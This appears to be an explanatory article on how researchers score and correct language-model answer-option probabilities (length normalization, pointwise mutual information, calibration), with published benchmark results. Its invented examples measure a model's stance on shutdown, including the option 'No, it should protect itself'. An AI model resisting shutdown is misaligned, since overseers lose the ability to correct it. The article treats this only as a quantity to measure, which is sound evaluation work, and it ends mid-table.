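# Normalization and calibration corrections for language model answer-option probabilities

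## How answer options are scored and why the scores are corrected

Normalization and calibration corrections adjust the probabilities that a language model gives to a fixed set of answers. Researchers use these probabilities to score models on multiple-choice tests and to find out which answer a model favours on a question of opinion, such as whether an AI system should let people switch it off. The probabilities depend on what the answers mean, but also on their length, how common their wording is, the letters that label them and their order. A correction is meant to remove one or more of the influences other than meaning.

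The corrections matter especially for base models, which are language models trained only to predict text and not yet trained to act as assistants. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) comes with an answer key, but a question about shutdown has none, so researchers measure the model's stance, meaning which answer it favours and how strongly.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

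Scoring an answer involves no generation. The researcher appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model over the whole string, and reads off the probability of each answer token at the point where it occurs. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation in full. For a prompt x and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₘ, the log-likelihood of the answer is

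log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1 and a log-likelihood of about −2.3 (using natural logarithms). A log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers. The simplest scheme takes the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's choice.

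The software that splits text into tokens may divide a prompt and an answer differently when they are separate than when they are joined, so a trailing space in the prompt can give the model an unfamiliar token sequence. The testing library that Biderman and colleagues maintain moves that space to the start of the answer.

### Cloze and lettered formats

In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, usually followed by "Answer:", and the researcher scores each full answer text separately as a continuation, so the order of the answers cannot affect the scores. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C, etc., and the researcher scores only the letters. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) also test a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the answers without letters and the researcher scores their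 full texts.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) argues for scoring option letters. Its main objection to the cloze format is that the score mixes how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as English. For example, a model asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth* may give the right one a low score because Shakespeare's phrasing is rare. Scoring letters avoids this problem because a letter doesn't carry the option's phrasing. It also lets the model compare the options and takes only one run of the model to score them all.

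Scoring the option letters requires the model to connect each letter with the text beside it, which many base models do badly. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, a question with the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans" in that order, and "A" got the highest probability. When they swapped "Pizza" and "French beans", "A" still had the highest probability.

Models differ widely in which format suits them better. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 72.4% accuracy for the base model GPT-NeoX-20B in the cloze format and 26.5% in the lettered format, about what guessing would give. They attributed the failure to the answer format, since the model clearly had much of the knowledge. Mixtral-8x7B did better with letters on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% in the cloze format.

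Something similar happens on questions closer to a stance. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, ran a social bias test in which "unknown" is the correct answer to ambiguous items. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B picked "unknown" on 0.6% of these items in the cloze format and 47.8% in the lettered format. The two results would give readers very different impressions of the model's prejudices.

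### Option share and option mass

The log-likelihoods of a set of options turn into percentages in two steps. Exponentiating each one gives back a probability. Dividing by the sum over all listed options then gives the option share:

option share of a = P(a | x) ÷ (sum of P over all listed options)

The sum in the denominator is the option mass, the total probability that the model gives to the listed options before rescaling. (It is a true probability only if no option is the beginning of another, as "No" is of "No, never".)

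Most stance studies report option shares. The usual method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models. They read the probabilities of the answer letters, ignored every other possible continuation, and rescaled the letter probabilities to sum to one. They handled the option of refusing to answer separately. This gave them a distribution over answers that they could compare with the distribution of human replies.

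With two options, the share depends only on the difference d between the two log-likelihoods, and equals 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) uses this form to measure how strongly an assistant model favours a harmful act over losing a goal. Small differences in log-likelihood become large differences in share, as the following example shows. Later sections reuse this example.

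**Example 1 (invented).** A cloze prompt asks a base model whether an AI should accept being shut down. There are two options.

| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Log-likelihood | Probability | Option share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 3 | −3.0 | 0.0498 | 99.998% |
| No, it should protect itself | 6 | 28 | −14.0 | 0.00000083 | 0.002% |

The difference is 11, so "Yes" is about 60,000 times as probable as the other answer. The raw share is not enough to establish near-total acceptance of shutdown, because an unknown part of the gap comes from comparing a single common word with a specific six-token sentence.

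The option mass in Example 1 is only about 5%. The other 95% belongs to continuations that are not on the list, but the rescaled scores don't show this. Some of these continuations may express the listed answers in other words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of one idea. Other continuations may be unrelated to the question.

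Santurkar and colleagues measured the total probability that models assigned to the answer options, which typically averaged at least 30%. They considered this reasonable, but most of a model's probability could still lie outside the answers.

A high probability mass on the answer options is only weak evidence that a model knows the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) measured this mass on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with and without each part of the prompt. When the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, the mass was about 0%. Listing the options without the question raised it to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points, though accuracy rose by about 12. The mass therefore mostly reflects whether the model has picked up the list of permitted answers,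 and a low value is a useful warning that it has not.

### Why researchers score options instead of holding a conversation

A base model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a survey question may be another survey question. Nothing in its training makes it reply or choose one of the listed options. For this reason, *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, scores answer probabilities for base models and asks for written answers only from models that can follow instructions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead first trained each of their three base models to give an option number, because their evaluation depended on that behaviour.

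Free-text answers also need a judge, because two replies can express the same view in different words. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Scoring answer options requires neither a judge nor repeated sampling.

Answer-option probabilities also suit surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, observe that a knowledge test uses only the model's most likely answer, whereas a survey measures the whole distribution over answers. Distortions are therefore more serious when measuring stances. A bias that lowers an option's share from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't change a test score, because that option is still the most likely, but it changes a measured stance considerably.

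Option scores don't show whether the model would have written any of the options. Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model that ranks the correct letter first among the four but would have written "Zygote" if it had answered freely.

### Four distortions

Each extra token adds a negative term to an answer's log-likelihood, so longer answers tend to score lower regardless of their meaning. Biderman and colleagues warn that raw scoring may often just select the shortest option.

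**Common wording.** Models give stock phrases high probability after almost any question and unusual phrases low probability, as with the line from *Macbeth*.

A model may give more probability to one answer label, such as a particular letter or the word "Yes", regardless of the question's content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still show extreme biases of this kind on yes-or-no questions.

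**A lean towards a position.** A model may favour whichever option comes first in the list, or last, whatever its label.

Length and commonness mainly affect scores in the cloze format, where the scored texts differ. Labels and positions mainly affect scores in the lettered format, where their effects are hard to separate because A is normally also the first option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured the combined effect on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. The base model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its MMLU accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

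Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of label and position. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, the figure barely changed (5.1). When they removed the letters, it fell to 1.0, which suggests that the labels were the main cause. In llama-30B, however, a marked imbalance remained without letters, so position played a part there as well. They found no regular pattern across models.

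Small models can be extremely biased toward an option's position or letter. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-135M a two-option test in which the correct answer always came first, and it scored 97.5%. With the options reversed, it scored 0.5%. In the cloze format it scored 47.6%, close to chance, so the lettered results reflected almost entirely a preference for the first position or its letter.

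**Example 2 (invented).** The researcher asks the same question about shutdown in a lettered prompt, with the options "accept" and "refuse", then runs it with the options in both orders and records the option shares.

| Order of options | Share of A | Share of B | Share of "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. accept, B. refuse | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A. refuse, B. accept | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The letter A scores higher in both orders, so a study that used only the first order would report that the model accepts shutdown, while one that used only the second would report that it resists shutdown.

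### Corrections as subtraction

Most corrections rest on one simple picture. The observed log-likelihood of an option is the sum of a part that reflects the question and a part that does not, so the researcher estimates the unwanted part and subtracts it:

corrected score of a = log P(a | x) − estimated distortion for a

Pointwise mutual information subtracts the answer's log-likelihood without the question. Contextual calibration divides each option's probability by its probability when the question is empty, which is a subtraction in logs. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as a prior for that letter multiplied by a belief about the option's content, so removing the prior is also a subtraction in logs. Length normalization instead divides the log-likelihood by the answer's length, and order averaging averages across different option orders so that the model's biases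 offset each other.

A distortion affects the option shares only if it differs between options, because subtracting the same number from every log-likelihood leaves the shares unchanged. A correction therefore only has to estimate these differences accurately, which depends on whether the model's bias toward an option can be separated from the option's content. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, have to assume that the prior for a letter stays the same when the options are reordered.

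Qian and colleagues note that only uncorrected scores are true probabilities of the model, and that the mutual-information correction can produce a "probability" greater than one.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" here means adjusting option scores to remove bias toward particular options. In most of machine learning, it instead means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

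A model's lean toward one answer can show up as a mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy. Abbas and colleagues compressed SmolLM2-135M by storing its weights at lower precision. On a set of yes-or-no questions, its expected calibration error rose by 0.154 and its share of "Yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%. Once they removed that shift, the error was 0.031 lower than before compression. They could check this because the questions had right answers. Questions about a model's stance have none, so removing a lean is the only kind of calibration available.

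## Length normalization: dividing by tokens, characters or bytes

Length is the easiest of these distortions to measure because a researcher can count it exactly. Dividing each log-likelihood by the answer's length needs no extra model runs, and in Example 1 it reverses the measured stance.

### Why longer answers get lower scores

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to every token in two answers, one two tokens long and the other ten. Each token adds about −1.2 to the log-likelihood, so the shorter answer scores −2.4 and the longer one −12. The longer answer is about 15,000 times less probable, although its tokens are no harder to predict.

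Adding words to an answer can never raise its log-likelihood. "No, never" cannot be more probable than "No", because every continuation that begins with "No, never" also begins with "No". When neither answer is an extension of the other, the longer one only tends to score lower. The second half of a proverb is easy to predict from the first and lowers the log-likelihood very little, so a long proverb can score higher than a short but unusual phrase.

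### The three formulas

The versions of length normalization differ only in what they count:

token score = log P(a | x) ÷ number of tokens in a

character score = log P(a | x) ÷ number of characters in a

byte score = log P(a | x) ÷ number of bytes in a

The token score is the average log-probability per token. Exponentiating it gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.32 for an answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's answers, uses this mean to measure how strongly a model favours an answer.

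Length-normalized means look like probabilities, but *MARS* (2024), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty, notes that they do not correspond to a probability distribution. Researchers can still rescale them into option shares. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) does this for pairs of answers and describes the result as a relative preference. The option mass, however, must be calculated from the raw log-likelihoods.

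The formulas give the following results for Example 1. Plain English letters take one byte each, so the byte scores equal the character scores.

| Scoring rule | Score of "Yes" | Score of "No, it should protect itself" | Option share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −3.0 | −14.0 | 99.998% |
| Per token | −3.0 ÷ 1 = −3.00 | −14.0 ÷ 6 = −2.33 | 34% |
| Per character | −3.0 ÷ 3 = −1.00 | −14.0 ÷ 28 = −0.50 | 38% |

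The model's predictions are the same in all three rows, but the summed scores suggest near-total acceptance of shutdown, while both length-normalized scores suggest moderate resistance.

### Why EleutherAI chose bytes

In most of its GPT-3 tests, OpenAI divided each answer's log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the answer. EleutherAI, the research group behind the testing library that Biderman and colleagues maintain, explains in a blog post why it did not do the same. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which varies between models. Two models could therefore give every string the same log-likelihood and still receive different token-normalized scores.

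Differences in tokenization can have a large effect. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "protect" and "itself" into two tokens each, so that the long answer in Example 1 has eight tokens. If the answer's log-likelihood is still −14, its token score rises to −1.75, and the share of "Yes" falls from 34% to 22%. A researcher comparing the two models would mistake this difference in tokenization for a difference in attitude. Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoids this problem because an answer has the same number of bytes for every model.

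Byte and character counts differ outside plain English text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an accented letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. Dividing by bytes instead of characters seldom changes which option scores highest, since the options for one question are normally all in the same script, but it does change the size of the scores.

### What "acc" and "acc_norm" report

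EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness library reports two accuracy figures for multiple-choice tests. "acc" is the fraction of questions for which the option with the highest log-likelihood is correct. "acc_norm" is calculated the same way, but each log-likelihood is first divided by the answer's length.

Documents define that length differently. EleutherAI's blog post measures it in bytes, as does *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark that uses lm-evaluation-harness. In the library's current documentation, *Metrics*, "acc_norm" divides by characters and a separate metric, "acc_bytes", divides by bytes. Many reports of model scores omit these details. Biderman and colleagues describe the report on Meta's first Llama models as better than average because it states the normalization for each task.

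The gap between "acc" and "acc_norm" depends on how much the answers differ in length. In *Evalita-LLM*, the two differ significantly on two tasks that mix short and long answers, but not with prompts whose answers have similar lengths.

Neither figure is enough for a stance study, because both depend only on which option scored highest. The library's Brier score compares the full set of option shares with the right answer, but it computes those shares from raw log-likelihoods. A researcher who wants length-corrected shares has to calculate them separately.

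### Side effects on option shares

Dividing by length also weakens preferences between answers of equal length, where there is no length bias to remove. Suppose two answers each have ten tokens and 50 characters, with log-likelihoods of −20 and −24. The first answer's share of the probability is 98% when computed from the summed log-likelihoods, 60% from the per-token averages and 52% from the per-character averages. The ranking doesn't change, but a stance study would report near-certainty if it used the sums and near-indifference if it used the per-character averages.

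This happens because dividing both scores by the same number shrinks the difference between them. Shares from different rules therefore can't be compared as measures of strength. Part of the gap between 34% and 38% in Example 1 comes from the choice of unit.

Dividing by characters can also distort a yes-or-no question, since "Yes" has three characters and "No" has two. If "Yes" has a log-likelihood of −1.2 and "No" has −1.0, "No" has the higher share on raw scores, at 55%. Per character, the scores become −0.4 and −0.5, and "Yes" has the higher share, at 52%. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses no length normalization on the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, because both answers are single tokens.

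### Why division can help

Length normalization raises accuracy on some benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for stance questions.

The simplest rationale for averaging is that it removes the penalty on longer answers. It would do this perfectly if log-likelihood were proportional to length, so that a typical ten-token answer had a log-likelihood exactly five times as negative as that of a typical two-token answer.

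An answer's length may also serve as a rough estimate of how improbable the answer was before the model saw the question. Long strings are improbable in general because there are so many of them. If each token lowers the log-probability by about the same amount without the question, length provides this estimate with no extra computation. Dividing by length then ranks answers by the fraction of their prior improbability that the question removes. For example, an answer whose log-probability rises from −20 without the question to −10 with it has lost half of its improbability. Pointwise mutual information instead ranks answers by the amount removed, which here is 10. Length is a poor estimate when two answers are equally long but one uses much rarer words.

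Finally, accuracy could rise because of how people write tests. Correct statements often need qualifications that wrong ones don't, so the right answers in a benchmark may be longer on average. Any rule that favours long answers would then score higher, even if it didn't measure the model's beliefs any better. That gain would be no reason to trust the rule on a stance question, where it would favour whichever view takes more words to express.

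### Over-correction

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, accepted at ICML, found that dividing by length frequently over-corrects and creates a bias toward longer answers. Qian and colleagues write that character normalization removes the length bias, but this finding suggests that it does not always do so. The bias under each rule depends on how answer lengths are distributed, so raw scoring is appropriate in some conditions and division in others.

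*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plots log-likelihood against length for HellaSwag. The summed scores correlate negatively with length, as expected, and a visible correlation remains after division by bytes.

One likely cause is that an answer's opening words are often the hardest to predict, and the rest is easier once they are in place. An answer's total negative log-probability is then a fixed amount for the opening plus a smaller amount for each token. After dividing by length, the fixed amount adds less to the average for a long answer than for a short one. The following invented figures assume a fixed amount of 4 plus 1 per token, for two answers that the model favours equally apart from length.

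| Answer | Log-likelihood | Per token | Log-likelihood plus 1 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | −6 | −3.0 | −4 |
| 10 tokens | −14 | −1.4 | −4 |

The sum favours the short answer and the average favours the long one. Adding back the cost of each token produces the tie.

In Example 1, dividing by length can let the long answer win even when it is far less probable than "Yes". "Yes" scores −1.00 per character, so the 28-character answer beats it with any log-likelihood above −28. At −28, the long answer would be about 70 billion times less probable than "Yes". With per-token division, the threshold is −18, at which the long answer would be about 3 million times less probable.

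### Bayesian accuracy

Oostermeijer proposes a replacement called Bayesian accuracy, which computes the posterior probability of each candidate answer under an explicit prior over answer length. The prior is an assumption, made before looking at the scores, about how likely answers of each length are. The method removes linear effects of length and needs no additional runs of the model. It consistently showed less length bias than raw or length-normalized accuracy across the benchmarks Oostermeijer tested, with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

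Bayes' rule shows why a prior can succeed where division fails. A posterior probability is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so in logs the prior is something to add:

corrected score of a = log P(a | x) + log prior(length of a)

If each extra token typically lowers the log-likelihood by c, a prior whose logarithm rises by c per token cancels the loss. The last column of the table above applies this correction with c = 1. The correction adds the same amount to the scores of two equally long answers, so it preserves the difference between them, which division would shrink.

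In a stance study, the prior is hard to choose. The two answers in Example 1 differ by 11 in log-likelihood and by five tokens in length, so they tie when c is 2.2. The share of "Yes" is 97% when c is 1.5 and 2% when c is 3. The right value cannot be determined from a single question with two options, so the researcher would have to estimate c from many other questions and assume that it applies to this one. Oostermeijer's results are good evidence that a length prior removes length bias on benchmarks better than division does, but they do not make the percentage for one short and one long answer reliable.

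### When the right answer is the short one

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, measured the effect of a length correction when the right answer is short and when it is long. They tested models that answer questions about images, giving them a photograph, for instance of a bird, and four lettered descriptions for each question. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the descriptions so that the right one was short and the other three long, or the reverse.

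Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model, was strongly biased toward long descriptions. On bird questions that did not name the species, its accuracy was 93.4% when the correct description was long and 26.6% when it was short. Full length normalization changed these figures to 85.8% and 41.9%. On dog questions that named the breeds, normalization raised accuracy by 8.2 points when the correct answer was short and lowered it by 6.6 points when it was long, so overall accuracy improved little.

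Dividing by the token length raised to the power 0.1, a weaker correction, had a smaller effect in both directions. The two bird figures were then 30.5% and 92.2%.

These numbers are weak evidence about base models in the cloze format. In a lettered prompt the answer is a single letter, so the preference for long descriptions must come from how the model processes the options in the prompt, not from adding up log-probabilities. The direction of the change is also puzzling. Dividing a negative log-likelihood by a larger length moves it closer to zero, so the paper's formula should have helped the long options, but the short ones gained. The experiment is more useful for showing that applying one correction to every question can fix some errors and cause others.

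Atabuzzaman and colleagues found the same trade-off with a method that reads the model's prediction from its earlier layers. A uniform version raised accuracy on the short-answer bird questions to 45.5% but lowered it to 24.7% on the long-answer ones. The method improved both only when the researchers specified whether the correct answer was the short or the long one, which nobody can do for a question about shutdown.

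### Blunt and hedged answers

Stance questions often offer a blunt answer and a guarded one, which is nearly always longer. Suppose the researcher adds a third option to Example 1: "That depends on the situation and on who is asking". It has ten tokens, 50 characters and an invented log-likelihood of −16.

| Answer | Share from sums | Share per token | Share per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 99.998% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
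| No, it should protect itself | 0.002% | 27.8% | 35.7% |
| That depends on the situation and on who is asking | 0.0002% | 57.9% | 42.7% |

Either kind of division moves the hedge from last place to first. A study that used sums would describe the model as blunt and compliant, and one that divided by length would describe it as evasive.

Dividing by length favors hedges because they consist largely of common words in a familiar order. An extra token raises an answer's average whenever it is more predictable than the average so far. "No, it should protect itself" has a token score of −2.33, or about 10% probability per token, so adding any token more probable than that raises its score. Padding an answer with "in some cases" or "at least to some extent" can therefore increase its share even if the meaning barely changes. Under summed scoring, the same padding can only lower the score.

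The safest remedy is to write options of similar length and form, so that the scores need less correction. *Recompute or Reuse?* follows a related rule when it compares two candidates, scoring both as letters or both as answer texts. If a hedge cannot be as short as "Yes", the researcher can lengthen the blunt answers, for example to "Yes, it should accept being shut down". The researcher can also test the scoring rule directly by writing the same hedge at several lengths. If the hedge's share of the probability rises with each extra phrase while its meaning stays the same, part of the model's apparent caution is an effect of length.

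## Pointwise mutual information: how much the question raises an answer

Length only estimates how improbable an answer was before the model saw the question. To calculate pointwise mutual information (PMI), the researcher measures this improbability directly by running the model on the answer without the question.

### Why a sensible answer can score badly

Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed PMI as a general scoring rule for multiple-choice tests, illustrate the problem using a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. A person who wants to submerge himself in water must choose among "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model may give it a very low probability because much of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. They call this splitting of probability "surface form competition".

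Their second example concerns the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" in the list, "Canada" has the higher probability. Generic answers such as "I don't know" have the opposite problem. They often get a high probability, which matters for any opinion survey that lists one as an option.

### The formula

In its basic form, the PMI of an answer a and a question x is

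PMI = log P(a | x) − log P(a)

Suppose that "Cup" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the question and 2 in 1,000 with it, while "Whirlpool bath" goes from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. With the question, "Cup" is still 20 times as probable as "Whirlpool bath". But the question only doubled the probability of "Cup", for a PMI of 0.7, and multiplied that of "Whirlpool bath" by 1,000, for a PMI of 6.9. A PMI of zero means the question made no difference, and a negative PMI means it made the answer less likely.

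The term P(a) is hard to estimate. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to continue documents, and an answer with nothing before it could come from a novel, a recipe or an exam. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(a) varied wildly. They therefore put a domain premise in place of the question, meaning a short generic string that sets up the right kind of text:

PMI score of a = log P(a | x) − log P(a | domain premise)

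This is called domain-conditional PMI. The premise is usually the end of the original prompt, such as "because" for a question about causes, "the answer is:" for a science question, or "The story continues:" for a story. The method needs two scores per option instead of one, but an option that recurs across many questions needs only one premise score.

### Ranking answers by how well they predict the question

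Bayes' rule gives another way to read the score. The probability of the answer and question together can be factored in either order, so

P(a | x) ÷ P(a) = P(a and x) ÷ [P(a) × P(x)] = P(x | a) ÷ P(x)

Ranking the options by PMI is the same as ranking them by P(x | a), the probability of the question given the answer, because P(x), the probability of the question, is the same for every option. An answer scores well if it would help someone guess the question. "Whirlpool bath" narrows the possible questions much more than "Yes", which could answer millions of them.

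The equality is exact for a single consistent probability distribution. In practice, the answer's probability given the premise only approximates P(a), and a language model's predictions may be inconsistent when the same text is reordered. The two rankings can therefore differ.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had already used a version of PMI in its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), with "Answer: " or "A: " as the premise. OpenAI applied it only to the science questions in ARC and OpenBookQA and the reading-comprehension exams in RACE, because it had raised accuracy on their development questions. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, PMI had helped on 5 of the 17 datasets OpenAI tried.

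Researchers still use PMI, but only for some benchmarks. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the premise. *OLMES* justifies PMI on the grounds that some benchmarks have unusually worded answers that models are unlikely to generate.

Holtzman and colleagues ran a much wider comparison, on 16 tests and eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, without worked examples in the prompt. For the largest model, GPT-3 175B, PMI had the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% of the tests, and per-token scoring did on 18.75%. PMI's share was higher for every smaller model. The models are old, but the pattern of gains and losses is still informative. The table gives accuracy for GPT-3 175B in percent. The "premise only" column gives the accuracy from choosing the option most probable after the domain premise, without using the question.

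| Benchmark | Guessing | Premise only | Raw | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI beats raw scoring on the three benchmarks where the premise-only score is below chance, and loses on the two where that score is above chance. On OpenBookQA, the right answers tend to have less common wording than the wrong ones, so penalizing common wording improves accuracy. On HellaSwag, the right answers tend to be more probable even without the question, and PMI subtracts that useful information. One exception is COPA, a test of cause and effect, where PMI helped even though the premise-only score was slightly above chance (56.0%).

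Some of PMI's gains probably come from how people wrote the wrong answers. Researchers can use a benchmark's answer key to check whether an option's prior probability is misleading or informative, but a question about shutdown has no answer key, so they have to decide this by argument.

Holtzman and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each of the three benchmarks where PMI did not consistently win. On HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, many of which are on topic but strange in themselves. Per-token scores reflect this strangeness, and PMI largely cancels it. On ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". They considered BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, too hard for these models. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.2% on BoolQ, and GPT-3 175B with PMI scored 64.0%.

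The gains also depend on the prompt. Over 15 prompt wordings for SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, PMI had a higher average accuracy than raw scoring for every model. For GPT-3 175B, the average was 74.8% with PMI and 72.5% with raw scoring. The standard deviation across prompts was about 14 points with PMI and 16 with raw scoring, so changing the prompt could easily matter more than changing the scoring rule.

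### The reversed COPA test

Higher accuracy does not prove that PMI works by removing surface form competition. Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation on COPA, where each item has two options. In one item, the model must complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the options move into the prompt ("It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so"), and the model scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each.

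With only one string to score, different wordings cannot compete for probability. Raw, per-token and PMI scoring also choose the same option, because each rule adjusts both scores by the same amount. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw scoring, that accuracy should rise on the reversed items to roughly what PMI achieves on the original ones.

| Model | Raw, original | PMI, original | Any rule, reversed |
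|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.6B | 69.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-3 13B | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 |

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than PMI. Results for the two smaller models in the table fit that conclusion, but those for the two larger ones do not. Across all eight models, reversing the items raised raw accuracy for four, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. They suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, since "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. That may be right, but then the experiment cannot separate the effects of competition and awkward phrasing.

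A single item gives clearer evidence that wording matters. As explanations for why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second about 55 times less probable even though it explains the closing equally well. When the order was reversed, so that GPT-3 scored "the bar closed" given each time, the log-likelihood was about −12 in both cases.

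### A bound on surface form competition

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity. For each option, they take the probability of all wordings that mean the same thing and subtract the probability of the listed wording. The sum over all options is the amount of competition:

competition = sum over options of [P(all wordings of the option | x) − P(listed wording | x)]

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so this sum is impossible to calculate exactly. It does have a ceiling, because the missing wordings can only use probability that the listed options do not have:

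competition ≤ 1 − option mass

It follows that competition cannot have changed the model's top choice whenever

1 − option mass < P(top option | x) − P(second option | x)

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35. The option mass is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if that 0.10 belonged entirely to other words for a puddle, adding it to "Puddle" would give only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

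The same reasoning gives a range for an option share, which is more useful in a stance study. The reported share of "Whirlpool bath" is 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or 61%. The share could range from 55%, if the missing 0.10 all belonged to puddles, to 65%, if it all belonged to baths. In Example 1 the option mass is only about 5%, so the range for "Yes" runs from 5% to nearly 100%. The two listed scores cannot rule out that other ways of refusing shutdown have more total probability than "Yes".

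### Removing competition without gaining accuracy

Showing the model the permitted answers can reduce the missing probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA with three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with a plain list of the options, and the question with lettered options. They also varied the number of worked examples from zero to eight.

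With lettered options and one worked example, competition could not have changed the top choice on 54.6% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. With a plain list of options, the figure was only 22% to 38% for the weaker base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. The table shows two base models on CommonsenseQA with one worked example, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. "Ruled out" is the percentage of questions on which competition could not have changed the top choice.

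| Model and prompt | Ruled out | Option mass | Raw accuracy | PMI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B, question alone | 0% | 1.6% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| OPT 30B, plain list | 29.4% | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.2% |
| OPT 30B, letters | 54.6% | 97.3% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-3 davinci, question alone | 1.8% | 4.6% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci, plain list | 61.8% | 85.6% | 51.3% | 29.2% |
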